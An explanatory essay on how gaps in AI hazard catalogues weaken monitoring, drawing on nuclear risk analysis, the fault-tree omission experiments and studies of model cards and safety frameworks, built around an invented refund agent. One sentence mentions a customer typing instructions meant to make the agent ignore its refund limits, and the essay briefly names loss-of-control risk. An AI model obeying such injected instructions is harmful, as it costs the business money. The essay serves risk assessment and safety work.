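# Missing scenarios in AI hazard catalogues and their effect on monitoring

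## Hazard catalogues, monitoring and the meaning of completeness

A hazard catalogue is a structured list of the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers have compiled such lists for chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors for decades. Organisations that develop or deploy AI systems now compile them too, often calling them risk registers, risk taxonomies or threat models. The list helps people judge whether a system is safe enough to run. Staff also build their monitoring from it, so it determines what they watch for once the system is running. If nobody has thought of a hazard, the safety judgement leaves it out and, in most cases, no one watches for it.

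### Basic terms

A hazard is a source of potential harm, or a state of a system that can lead to harm. The first half of that definition is standard. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take it from the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an advanced AI system is safe, uses nearly the same words. A scenario is a path from a hazard, through one or more events, to a harmful consequence. The hazard alone does not determine the size of the risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, give the example of crossing the ocean, which is a great risk in a rowboat and a small one in a liner.

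A hazard catalogue is the structured list of hazards and scenarios that a risk assessment is based on. Analysts fill it from existing lists of documented risks or through elicitation, a structured procedure for drawing scenarios or judgements from people. A missing scenario is one that can occur and falls within the purpose of the assessment but is not in the catalogue. Completeness is the degree to which the catalogue contains the scenarios that matter, always relative to a stated scope and level of detail.

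Telemetry is the record a running system keeps of its own activity. A monitor is a person, rule or model that examines telemetry for signs of harm. An alert is a monitor's notice that something needs attention. Triage is deciding what an alert means, how serious it is and who must act.

### How a catalogue entry becomes a monitoring requirement

The example used throughout is invented. A retailer runs a customer-service agent, a language model that can read customer accounts and issue refunds. Before launch, the retailer's staff draw up a hazard catalogue with four entries: fraud by customers, disclosure of another customer's data, false statements of policy, and abusive language.

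Hazard catalogues can overlook a duplicate refund caused by a lost confirmation. An AI agent sends a refund order to the payment service, which pays the customer, but the confirmation gets lost on the way back. The agent's software reports a time-out after a set wait. With no confirmation on record, the agent sends the order again, and the customer receives the money twice. Nobody has committed fraud and no data has leaked. The agent's messages to the customer are polite and in line with policy, and the agent had permission to send each refund order, taken individually.

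*Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a typical safety engineering sequence in which analysts first identify hazards and hazardous events, then assess, control and monitor the risk from them. Monitoring therefore depends on what analysts identified at the start. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives one possible format for an entry, with fields for the hazard's source and description, the event that triggers it, the application, the users, the assets at stake and the potential effects. For the retailer's entry on disclosure, the source is the agent's access to every account. The trigger might be a customer typing in someone else's order number. The asset is the other person's address and purchase history, and the effect is a breach of privacy.

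To turn this entry into a monitoring requirement, someone has to identify a sign that would be visible while the scenario was happening. Here the sign is that the agent opens an account that does not belong to the logged-in customer. The telemetry must therefore record the identity of the customer and of every account the agent reads, so that a rule can compare them and raise an alert when they differ. The retailer also has to decide who receives the alert and give that person criteria for triage: whether the data reached the customer or stayed in the agent's working memory, how many people it concerned, and whether the law requires the retailer to notify them. The other three entries go through the same steps.

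| Catalogue entry | Sign | Telemetry needed | Monitor | Recipient of the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by customers | Many refund claims from one account | Claims and refunds by account | Rule with a monthly limit | Fraud team |
| Disclosure of another customer's data | Agent opens an account that is not the customer's | Identity of the customer and of each account read | Rule that compares the two | Privacy officer |
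| False statements of policy | Reply conflicts with the written policy | Full text of replies, policy in force that day | Second language model that checks replies | Customer-service manager |
| Abusive language | Insult or threat in a reply | Full text of replies | Text classifier | Customer-service manager |

None of these requirements includes recording time-outs or checking refunds against their purchases. A monitor for the repeated refund would be as simple as any in the table. It would send an alert whenever two refunds for the same amount were issued against one purchase within an hour. This monitor does not exist because no entry required it, and the tests and alert handling therefore omit the repeated refund too.

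Recall is the share of harmful events that a monitor detects, but it is calculated only over the events that someone counted as harmful. If the fraud rule catches 90 of every 100 fraudulent claims, its recall is 90%, but that figure excludes repeated refunds, which nobody counted. The rule might still flag a customer who receives several refunds in a month because of time-outs, though whoever receives the alert will be looking for a dishonest customer. Such a flag would be an incidental detection, meaning that a monitor built for something else detected a missing scenario.

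### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick, two consultants who worked on nuclear safety, gave the definition of risk that makes the role of the list explicit. A risk analysis, they wrote, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each line of the answer is a triplet ⟨*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*⟩, in which *sᵢ* describes a scenario, *pᵢ* is its probability and *xᵢ* measures the damage. The risk is the whole set:

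*R* = {⟨*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*⟩}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

The risk analyst Paté-Cornell still uses this definition, characterising quantitative risk by the probabilities and consequences of failure scenarios and citing the 1981 paper.

On this definition, the list is the risk itself, so far as the analyst can state it. Kaplan and Garrick accept that this makes risk relative to the observer. They give the example of a man who didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If anyone had asked him whether reaching into it was risky, he would have said of course not. The retailer's staff are in the same position with regard to the repeated refund.

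The effect of an omission shows up when the analyst adds up the list. Kaplan and Garrick arrange the scenarios in order of damage and, starting from the worst, sum the probabilities. The result is a curve that gives, for each level of damage *x*, the probability of suffering at least that much:

*P*(*x*) = sum of *pᵢ* over all scenarios with *xᵢ* ≥ *x*

For the sums to work, the scenarios must not overlap. The table below does this for the retailer with made-up figures for one year.

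| Scenario | Probability | Loss | Chance of at least this loss, four entries | Same, with the repeated refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive language | 10% | $1,000 | 65% | 90% |
| False statement of policy | 20% | $5,000 | 55% | 80% |
| Fraud by customers | 30% | $20,000 | 35% | 60% |
| Repeated refund (missing) | 25% | $40,000 | 5% | 30% |
| Disclosure of another customer's data | 5% | $200,000 | 5% | 5% |

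Omitting the scenario lowers the curve at every level of damage up to that scenario's own and leaves it unchanged above that level. At $40,000, the catalogue understates the chance of loss by a factor of six. A single summary figure such as expected loss, the sum of each probability times its damage, would hide most of this. Expected loss is $17,100 for the four entries and $27,100 with the fifth, an increase of less than 60%.

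Many working registers combine a hazard's probability and severity into a single figure. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments*, for example, ranks hazards by an index based on the product of the two. Kaplan and Garrick thought the formula "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance, and they preferred "probability *and* consequence". The product is convenient and often good enough for ranking hazards already on the list, but it is a poor guide to how much a missing hazard matters.

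### The residual category

Kaplan and Garrick themselves raised an objection to the definition. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), a large American assessment of nuclear accidents published in 1975, had argued that a finite analysis cannot cover the infinite list of possible scenarios, so the danger lies in the ones that nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this point about the method. They rejected the inference that nobody should build reactors, arguing that every alternative would also need a risk analysis, which would have the same defect.

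Their remedy was to add one more line, *s*ₙ₊₁, for all scenarios not otherwise on the list. This is the residual category, the "all other" entry that stands for whatever the catalogue does not name. With it the set is "logically complete". They admitted that this looks like a trick, and argued that it is a little more than one, because it replaces an open-ended worry with a question that has a numerical answer: what probability should the residual category have? (People asked for such a number tend to set it too low.)

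They pointed out that one piece of evidence is always available. No scenario in the residual category has happened yet, or the analysts would have listed it separately. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much weight to give this. Suppose that unlisted scenarios occur at a constant rate of φ a year. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is then *e*^(−φ*T*). Ten uneventful years make a rate of one a year almost incredible, since the chance of seeing none at that rate is about 1 in 22,000. They barely count against a rate of one a century, which would give ten uneventful years about 90% of the time. A clean record is therefore strong evidence against frequent surprises but only weak evidence against rare ones.

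The argument also assumes that analysts would notice a new kind of accident. Kaplan and Garrick could assume this for reactors, but it often fails for software. The retailer's agent could repeat refunds for months without anyone knowing, since customers who receive money twice seldom complain. The record would show no unlisted events even though they were happening. Before an organisation treats such a record as evidence about the residual category, it needs some reason to believe that it would have noticed an unlisted event. The damage *x*ₙ₊₁ is even harder to estimate, because Kaplan and Garrick's treatment of the residual concerns its frequency, and an organisation cannot infer from a record with no events how bad one would be.

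### Four meanings of completeness

A developer or an auditor who calls a catalogue complete can mean any of four things. In practice, a catalogue can be complete in one of these senses and badly deficient in another.

*Category completeness* means that every broad kind of harm has a heading. Published taxonomies of AI risk help most with this, since an analyst can compare the catalogue with a taxonomy to find missing headings. Ziosi and colleagues report a recommendation that developers use such taxonomies to reduce blind spots, and a warning from the same source that a taxonomy without empirical data may give a misleading sense of completeness. If the retailer's staff had added a heading for financial error, they would have closed a gap at this level, but they might still not have thought of time-outs.

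*Scenario completeness* means that every scenario under a heading is present. It has no natural stopping point. Kaplan and Garrick observe that their own "scenarios" are really categories. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. Analysts therefore choose one scenario to represent a set of those found in the analysis, which Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, call a reference accident scenario. This works for calculating damage if the scenarios in the set do similar harm. For monitoring, they must also leave similar signs. "Fraud by customers" covers both a customer who sends back an empty box and one who types instructions meant to make the agent ignore its refund limits. Both cost the retailer money, but a rule that counts claims per account will miss the second customer if he needs only one claim.

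*Method completeness* means that analysts have filled in every cell of the form their method prescribes. In a hazard and operability study, for example, analysts apply a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "less", to each step of a process and ask what each deviation would lead to. Applying "more" to the step "issue refund" should lead them to consider the repeated refund. But an analyst could just as easily write "refund larger than the purchase price" and move on to the next cell, in which case the full form would still omit the repeated refund. Claims of completeness often refer to method completeness because an auditor can verify it by inspection.

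*World completeness* means that the catalogue covers everything that can in fact happen. The critics of the Reactor Safety Study had this sense in mind, and the public is likely to understand the claim this way when a company says it has assessed a product's risks.

### Deliberate exclusion and oversight

A scenario can be missing from a hazard catalogue because somebody decided to leave it out or because nobody thought of it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked out this distinction in more detail than any AI framework, in its guidance on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates accident frequencies from models of how a plant can fail. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) defines completeness uncertainty as the uncertainty from contributors to risk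 that the model does not account for. It divides these into contributors that the analysts know about but have not modelled and contributors that are unknown.

In their account, known omissions have several causes. A plant may have no model of earthquakes or of accidents during shutdown. Analysts may have left out a mechanism because they thought its contribution was negligible or lacked the resources to model it. Some effects, such as those of ageing equipment or of how an organisation is run, have no agreed method of modelling. Omissions in this last group are hard to classify as either decisions or oversights, because everyone knows that organisations influence safety, yet the models leave that influence out.

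For known omissions, NUREG-1855 prescribes screening, a procedure for showing that the missing item cannot affect the decision. Analysts can screen out some items on qualitative grounds, such as an avalanche at a plant in the middle of a desert. Other items need a quantitative analysis, and the most cautious kind is a bounding analysis, which combines the worst credible outcome with an upper limit on its likelihood. If the item's contribution to risk is negligible even under those assumptions, the analysts may leave it out, provided they document why. A licensee who omits an item without sufficient justification can expect the NRC's staff to reject the application as a risk-informed one.

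AI developers face weaker demands. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the documents in which AI companies set out the dangers they will test for and how they plan to respond. One criterion is whether the company documents and justifies the risks it excludes. One framework received 0% on this criterion because it left out nuclear and radiological risks, AI research and development, and manipulation without giving a reason. It also received 0% for its search for unknown risks, because it described no procedure for finding them through open-ended red-teaming before deployment. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm to learn how it can. Outside readers of such a framework cannot tell whether the company examined manipulation and set it aside or never considered it.

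Excluded and forgotten scenarios have the same immediate effect on monitoring, since neither has a monitor. But a documented exclusion is easier to correct, because somebody can later check whether the reason for it still holds. Suppose the retailer's staff had considered the repeated refund and dismissed it because a clerk approved every payment. When the retailer removed the clerk, staff could have seen from the note that they needed to reconsider the scenario. Ziosi and colleagues ask for records that make such checks possible. They say a register should document the risks, the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods, and the changes from one version to the next.

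A scenario that analysts deliberately excluded also counts as missing, in the sense defined above, if they wrongly judged it negligible, but not if it lies outside the purpose of the assessment.

Screening works only for omissions that somebody can name, as NUREG-1855 acknowledges. The retailer could have bounded the cost of repeated refunds by multiplying the largest permitted refund by the number of retries and the number of refunds in a long outage, but only after someone had identified repeated refunds as a hazard. For unknown contributors, the guidance uses other methods, such as safety margins, and it includes a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action among the ways to address completeness uncertainty. Monitoring therefore has to cover hazards missing from the catalogue, which is difficult when the monitors are derived from that catalogue.

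### Why nobody can prove a catalogue complete

In 1977 the NRC asked a group of outside experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the Reactor Safety Study. The study had used event trees, which start from an initial failure and branch at each safeguard according to whether it works, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound but found that the study had greatly understated its error margins. They also wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when constructing such trees, and that any calculation that uses them remains open to revision and to doubt about its completeness.

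An event tree contains only the consequences of the starting events that somebody put into it, and the technique does not generate those events. Proving that the list of starting events is complete would require comparing it with a list of everything that can happen, and anyone who had that second list would not need the first. The same is true of a catalogue of AI hazards, whatever method produced it.

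The committee warned against the superficial answer that all such analyses are incomplete by definition. It asked for an approach to completeness and the ability to demonstrate, with reasonable assurance, that only small contributions are missing, rather than proof that nothing is. It defined a significant omission as one that changes the overall risk by a factor of two or more. That standard is usable, but the retailer's figures show that it needs a stated measure of risk. Omitting the repeated refund changes the expected loss by less than a factor of two, but changes the chance of losing $40,000 by much more than that.

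The committee then split the question of completeness into two parts that need different evidence. The first is whether the analysts discarded too many sequences that they had identified as improbable. Rough estimates of the number and probability of those sequences give at least a partial answer. Lewis and colleagues had no reason to doubt the study's claim that the discarded sequences added up to little, but they had not verified it independently. The second is whether the analysts had enough engineering insight to identify all the significant sequences in the first place. Calculation can't settle this, so the committee looked to experience. In the three years since the study appeared, nobody had shown a new sequence to be important. Several hundred reactor-years had passed, in which one might have expected precursors of any major unlisted accidents to begin to appear. None had been recognized,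 with the possible exception of the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

The members disagreed about how much this proved. Some concluded that unidentified sequences might add between a small increment and a small multiple of the estimated risk, but nothing like a factor of ten. Some had "a nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, questioned whether anyone could apply the method to a system as complex as a nuclear plant well enough to be confident that the total probability of all accident sequences, known and unknown, was well below the limit set by experience. They all had the same record, but several hundred reactor-years can rule out only a high rate of surprises, not a low one, as the arithmetic of the residual category implies.

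Two practical demands followed: that potentially significant new sequences and precursors be analysed as they appear, in the same way as the original ones, and that the analysis be open to peer review. The committee found the study very difficult to review because a reader could hardly follow any calculation from beginning to end. Outsiders cannot get reasonable assurance from a catalogue they cannot follow, however thorough the work behind it. Because the assurance applies to the system as it was when the analysts examined it, the catalogue also needs revalidation, a scheduled or triggered re-examination of whether it still fits the system.

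### Hard cases

The definitions have to apply to cases that are less clear than the repeated refund, such as a new combination of hazards already in the catalogue. For example, a customer falsely tells the retailer's agent that the shop takes back opened goods without a receipt. The agent agrees and repeats this as policy, and the customer then claims a refund under it. The catalogue includes both customer fraud and false statements of policy, but not this combination of the two.

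Lewis and colleagues considered the parallel problem in reactors, where several separate failures with no common cause can join branches of different event trees. They found no difficulty in principle, because the combined sequence, once written down, looks like any other event tree. The difficulty is whether the analysts are wise enough to think of it. Since a scenario is a path, a new path through familiar hazards is a new scenario, but nobody can list them all. Four entries yield 11 combinations of two or more, and 20 entries yield more than a million. The catalogue's stated level of detail has to determine which combinations to include. For monitoring, a workable test is whether the combination does greater harm than its parts, leaves a different sign or needs a different person to act. The opened-goods case meets this test. The fraud rule detects only a single claim and raises no alert,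 while the policy monitor sends the customer-service manager what looks like a slip of wording, so triage will go wrong unless the catalogue includes the combination.

An entry as broad as "loss of control" has the opposite problem of seeming to cover too much. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) has such a category, "Lack of Control Enforcement", for risks from AI systems that pursue goals other than those their designers intended. The category is a useful heading and contributes to category completeness, but it does not meet the definition of a scenario because it names no events and no particular consequence. It does not even clearly include the repeated refund, in which the agent pursued the goal it had, getting the customer's money back, but did so once too often. Every catalogue entry is a category to some degree, so the boundary between categories and scenarios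 has to depend on how entries are used. An entry is specific enough for monitoring when an engineer who reads it can say what sign to look for and which records would contain it. A catalogue that lists "loss of control" with nothing beneath it is missing all the scenarios that belong in that category.

The last case is an "other" entry with no monitor behind it. In Kaplan and Garrick's scheme this entry completes the set, and it is useful in calculating risk because it reserves some probability for the unforeseen. It does not help with monitoring, because no one can write a rule for "other" and no telemetry corresponds to it. If the retailer's staff added the entry to their catalogue, the agent would go on repeating refunds and nobody would hear of it. The entry counts towards completeness for monitoring only if the retailer attaches a way to detect harm without knowing its cause, such as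 a monthly comparison of refunds paid with refunds owed, or a named person to whom shop staff can report anything odd.

Even a hazard that a catalogue names can receive too little attention. The Reactor Safety Study identified human error, small losses of coolant and transients (disturbances to a reactor's normal running) as important contributors to risk. Three years later, Lewis and colleagues found that neither the NRC's research priorities nor its regulatory priorities adequately reflected this.

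## Why catalogues have gaps and why readers overlook them

People who read a list of possible failures usually underestimate what it leaves out. Psychologists showed this in the 1970s with a fault tree for a car that will not start.

### The fault-tree experiments

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) varied three features of a fault tree, but only the removal of whole branches matters for hazard catalogues. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reprinted the instructions and results for that part of the study.

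The full tree had six main branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Specific causes, such as corroded terminals or too little fuel, were listed under them, and a seventh branch was labelled "All Other Problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and divided the 100 among the branches. Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Everyone's instructions stated that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

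Ignition systems fail whether or not a diagram includes them, so the delays from a removed branch belong under "all other". Students who saw the full diagram put 7.8 delays there and 39.0 under starting, ignition and mischief. Students who never saw those three branches should have put 46.8 under "all other", but they put only 14.0 there.

| Participants and branches removed | "All other" with the full tree | "All other" expected after removal | "All other" given | Share of removed delays that reached "all other" |
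|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 | 16% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 | 28% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 | 41% |

Students assigned most of the delays from the missing branches to the branches that remained. When starting, ignition and mischief were missing, the battery's share rose from 26.4 to 43.2 percent, although these students had no new information about batteries. If they had been entirely unaware of the missing branches and had scaled up the remaining figures to total 100, they would have put 12.8 percent under "all other", which is very close to what they did.

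The mechanics in the last row averaged about 15 years' experience. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people. They did a little better than that description suggests, moving 41% of the removed delays to "all other", compared with 16% for students given the same tree. The size of the difference is uncertain because only 16 mechanics saw the shortened tree and 13 the full one. Even the mechanics left more than half of the removed delays unaccounted for.

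The experiment shows that two similar groups gave very different answers to the same question because one saw a shorter diagram. Students and mechanics disagreed about how often batteries are to blame, and the experiment can't show who was right about cars because the expected figures come from the answers of people who saw the full tree, not from repair records.

A second study repeated the result. It also found that people who saw a shortened tree judged the overall chance of a starting failure to be lower than people who saw the full tree did. In Kaplan and Garrick's arithmetic, omitting a scenario lowers the calculated risk. Readers of a shortened tree make a similar error by intuition.

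Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) found the same bias in managers, and that having them generate more causes reduced it. Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, compared people who knew more and less about the subject of the tree. Those who knew more were more accurate and less biased, but even they did not fully adjust for what was missing. The mechanics' results fit this finding better than they fit the claim that expertise makes almost no difference. An organisation that asks a specialist to review its catalogue can expect only partial protection from this bias.

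### Why "all other" gets too little

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability, ambiguity and credibility as explanations. They varied how credible the cover story was. To isolate the effect of availability, they separately observed people generating causes of the fault.

The availability explanation is that people tend to judge something likely if examples come easily to mind, and it is easier to think of examples for a named branch than for "all other". The ambiguity explanation is that people do think of the missing causes but file them under a remaining branch because the branch names are loose. For example, someone who thinks of a faulty starter motor may count it as battery trouble. The credibility explanation is that readers assume whoever drew the tree would have included anything important.

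A new manager reading the retailer's four-entry catalogue could overlook the missing entry for a lost confirmation in any of these three ways. She might never think of a lost confirmation. She might think of it but assume that "fraud by customers" covers any refund that should not have gone out. Or she might assume that the people who built the agent would have listed such a fault if it could happen. Generating more possible causes helps in the first case, and defining the entries more tightly helps in the second. In the third, she needs to know how the authors searched for hazards and what they did not examine.

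A caveat on the cover page is probably the weakest remedy. Participants in the original experiment had plain instructions not to assume the tree was complete, and a labelled branch for whatever it omitted, but they still gave that branch far too little weight. This suggests that the tree's credibility isn't the whole explanation, though readers may well skip over a routine warning. A residual category is easy to add to a hazard catalogue, but readers will tend to treat it as small.

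### What experts leave out

The experiments concern people who read a list that someone else has shortened, but people who write lists have related difficulties. Slovic and colleagues collected cases in which experts overlooked or misjudged a route to disaster, and these cases fall into recognisable types.

Some of the omissions concerned how components affect one another. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At Browns Ferry, the possible exception that Lewis's committee noted in the reactor record, the analysis had treated several safety systems as independent, but their cables ran close together and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. The retailer's repeated refund is a smaller example of the same problem. The agent, the network and the payment service each behave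 as designed or fail in an ordinary way, and the loss comes from how they interact.

Other omissions involve human behaviour. At Three Mile Island, poorly trained operators in a badly designed control room repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's condition. In a less obvious case, dams and levees made floods rarer, which encouraged people to build on the flood plain, and the average yearly loss ended up higher than before. A monitor can also encourage people to take more risk. If the fraud rule makes the retailer's managers feel safe enough to double the agent's refund limit, they create a scenario that did not exist when their staff wrote the catalogue.

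Catalogues can also omit slow harms, because an analyst who pictures hazards as events with a date will miss harm that accumulates. People had long recognised accidents to coal miners as a harm of coal-fired power, but they were slow to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems.

Experience also limits which hazards people consider. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains seemed to worry about losses no greater than those from floods they had recently experienced. A team that builds its catalogue from its own past incidents may likewise miss worse ones, however conscientious it is.

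Whoever compiles a catalogue must also decide when to stop, which requires judging how much remains unknown, and people are poor at this. In one test that Slovic and colleagues report, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. The sample was small and the task was not compiling a catalogue, but the engineers were specialists working in their own field.

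### What AI developers and researchers list

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collects the risks that developers report in model cards, the short documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. It compares these risks with two other sources, the MIT AI Risk Repository and the AI Incident Database. The repository is the largest collection of risks identified by researchers, and held 967 risks from 43 published frameworks at the time of the study. The database is a public record of cases in which AI systems caused harm or failed.

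Most model cards on Hugging Face do not describe any risks. In July 2024 the site held 461,181 cards, of which 64,116 had a section on risks or limitations. About 85% of those sections had no substantive content, usually because the developer had not filled in the template. Only 9,668 cards, around 2% of the total, had substantive risk sections, and many of these contained text copied from other cards. The proportion of cards with any risk section had fallen from 17% in 2022 to 14%. Rao and colleagues suspect that developers who adapt an existing model reuse its original risk section. If so, an omission in the first card passes to the cards of every model built on it, and readers may mistake the repeated text for agreement among developers.

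The cards that do report risks have a very different emphasis from the other two sources. The table shows the share of entries in each category. The researchers' figure in the first row is the remainder after subtracting their other five figures.

| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, and system failures and limitations | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
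| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. The developers' gap on malicious use is large: it accounts for 4% of the risks they mention but 22% of incidents. The researchers' gap on malicious use is only five percentage points. The language model GPT-4o did much of the sorting, and its labels matched those of human coders on 84% of a sample of 50 risks from the cards. Most of the mismatches between its labels and the repository's own involved malicious use, misinformation and system failures. These categories overlap, so differences of a few points between them deserve little weight.

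These shares also measure attention rather than coverage. If a developer writes nine entries on bias and one precise entry on fraud, the list includes fraud even though its share is only 10%. Another developer could give half of a list to fraud and still miss the kind that occurs. For a catalogue's users, the more important finding may be that many entries are vague. Rao and colleagues found cards with warnings that a model "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion". One text-to-video model has the entry "outputs realistic faces". That entry arguably covers a case in the incident database in which fraudsters used deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. But an engineer could not derive a monitor from the entry, or tell which of many possible harms its author had in mind.

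The researchers' list has a different weakness, which is easy to miss because the list is so long. Its 967 risks average about 22 per framework, so an organisation that uses a single framework as its checklist covers only a small part of them. The exact share is hard to determine because the same risk can appear in several frameworks, and the repository counts it each time. For the same reason, neither 967 nor any later total is a count of distinct risks, and a longer list may mean only that more people have written down the same risk.

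### What safety frameworks commit companies to look for

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The risk identification criteria mainly concern whether a company classifies known risks, searches for unknown ones, and works out how a risk would lead to harm. The median score on these criteria is 16%.

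Most companies score close to zero on commitments to find previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on categories fixed in advance, such as chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, and define no process for detecting other threats. Companies could improve a great deal by borrowing from one another, but according to the evaluation, a company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve makes on each criterion would still score only 47% for risk identification.

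The scores measure what companies promise in their documents. A company may run open-ended tests for unfamiliar dangers without mentioning them, or promise such tests and run them badly. The criteria come from older industries, and according to the evaluation, low scores may be natural in such a young field. Even so, a reader outside the company has only the document. When a framework excludes a domain without giving a reason, as one does with manipulation and nuclear risks, that reader is in the same position as the students who were shown the shortened tree.

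According to the evaluation, gaps in a hazard catalogue matter more for AI than they did for aircraft. Older industries built their lists of hazards largely by learning from accidents. Some of the harms that the frameworks address could be irreversible or worldwide, so a developer can't rely on the first occurrence to show what was missing.

### Models without their surroundings

Some of these gaps come from how the work is divided. Developers write entries based on what they know about their models and on controlled tests done before deployment. Rao and colleagues found precise notes on texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) and on errors in splitting text into tokens, but very little on what people do with the output. They cite Velázquez and colleagues, whose earlier analysis of the incident database found that most incidents arose where people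 interact with a system.

A developer can hardly be blamed for not foreseeing every use of a general-purpose model. The retailer's repeated refund could not appear in a model card because it depends on a payment service, a time-out setting and a retry rule, none of which the model's developer chose or knew about. The scenario arises when the retailer connects these parts, so the retailer has to find it. But if its staff start from the developer's documents, they may mistake a list of model failures for a list of system failures.

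In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) doubt that fault trees and event trees alone give deep insight into catastrophic risk from AI, because such risk involves technical, economic, political and social factors and their interactions, as well as failures of individual components.

Rao and colleagues propose that every risk entry should at least state the situation in which the harm might occur. That would help, but someone who knows the situation has to write the entry. Rao and colleagues note that their comparison lacks the views of users, affected communities, consumer groups and specialists in fields such as healthcare and finance. A clerk who handles refund complaints knows things about failed payments that machine-learning engineers and academic taxonomists are unlikely to think of.

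### Incidents that reach the news

Incident records can include harms that nobody foresaw, but they omit harms that go unnoticed or unreported. By January 2025 the AI Incident Database held 869 incidents based on 4,406 media reports, which contributors submit and volunteer editors review. A harm enters the database only if somebody notices it and connects it with an AI system, and in most cases a journalist also has to find it worth a story. The retailer's refunds would be missing because nobody would have noticed the problem.

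Combs and Slovic (1979) counted the reports of 41 causes of death in two American newspapers on opposite coasts, in alternate months over a year. Emphysema killed more Americans than homicide, but one paper ran 329 articles on homicide and one on emphysema, while the other ran 199 on homicide and none on emphysema. Diseases as a whole killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles on accidents.

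The two newspapers also had nearly the same bias, with a correlation of .98 between their article counts. So if news sources all over-report the same kinds of events, adding them to an incident database will make it bigger but not necessarily more representative.

People's estimates of the number of deaths from each cause correlated with the number newspapers reported, at .89 for one paper and .85 for the other, after allowing for how common each cause really was. Slovic and colleagues caution that public concern can also shape what papers print. The direction of influence hardly matters to someone compiling a catalogue, because an expert's memory and a database of press reports are not independent sources if both depend on what the press found interesting.

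AI harms probably divide along the same line. A deepfake of a politician is easy to report as an event, while a gradual decline in the quality of people's jobs is much harder. Rao and colleagues regard researchers' attention to socioeconomic harm (18% of entries against 4% of incidents) as forward-looking, because such harms develop slowly and are hard to trace. But the same difference in reporting could also inflate the share of fraud and disinformation among recorded incidents, and so exaggerate the blind spot they find there. The database shows that these harms happen, but its percentages don't measure how often they happen relative to others.

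### Rules about scope

Rules can also determine in advance which risks people look for. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models). A provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The Code names four systemic risks they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

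The Code treats the four named risks as a minimum and also obliges signatories to look for other systemic risks that their model could pose. On paper, this avoids the main fault that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found in the companies' own documents, which is a fixed list of risks with no search for others. It is unclear how much this wider duty will achieve. A regulator can easily see whether a framework addresses each of the four named risks, because they have agreed labels. The wider duty resembles the "all other" branch, to which people reliably give too little weight. The companies' record on unknown risks suggests that they will neglect this duty too, although the evaluation scored frameworks against its own criteria and did not test compliance with the Code.

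California's law, SB-53, may have a similar effect for a different reason. It requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. What counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A cautious company lawyer could conclude that every additional commitment to search adds to the risk of being fined.

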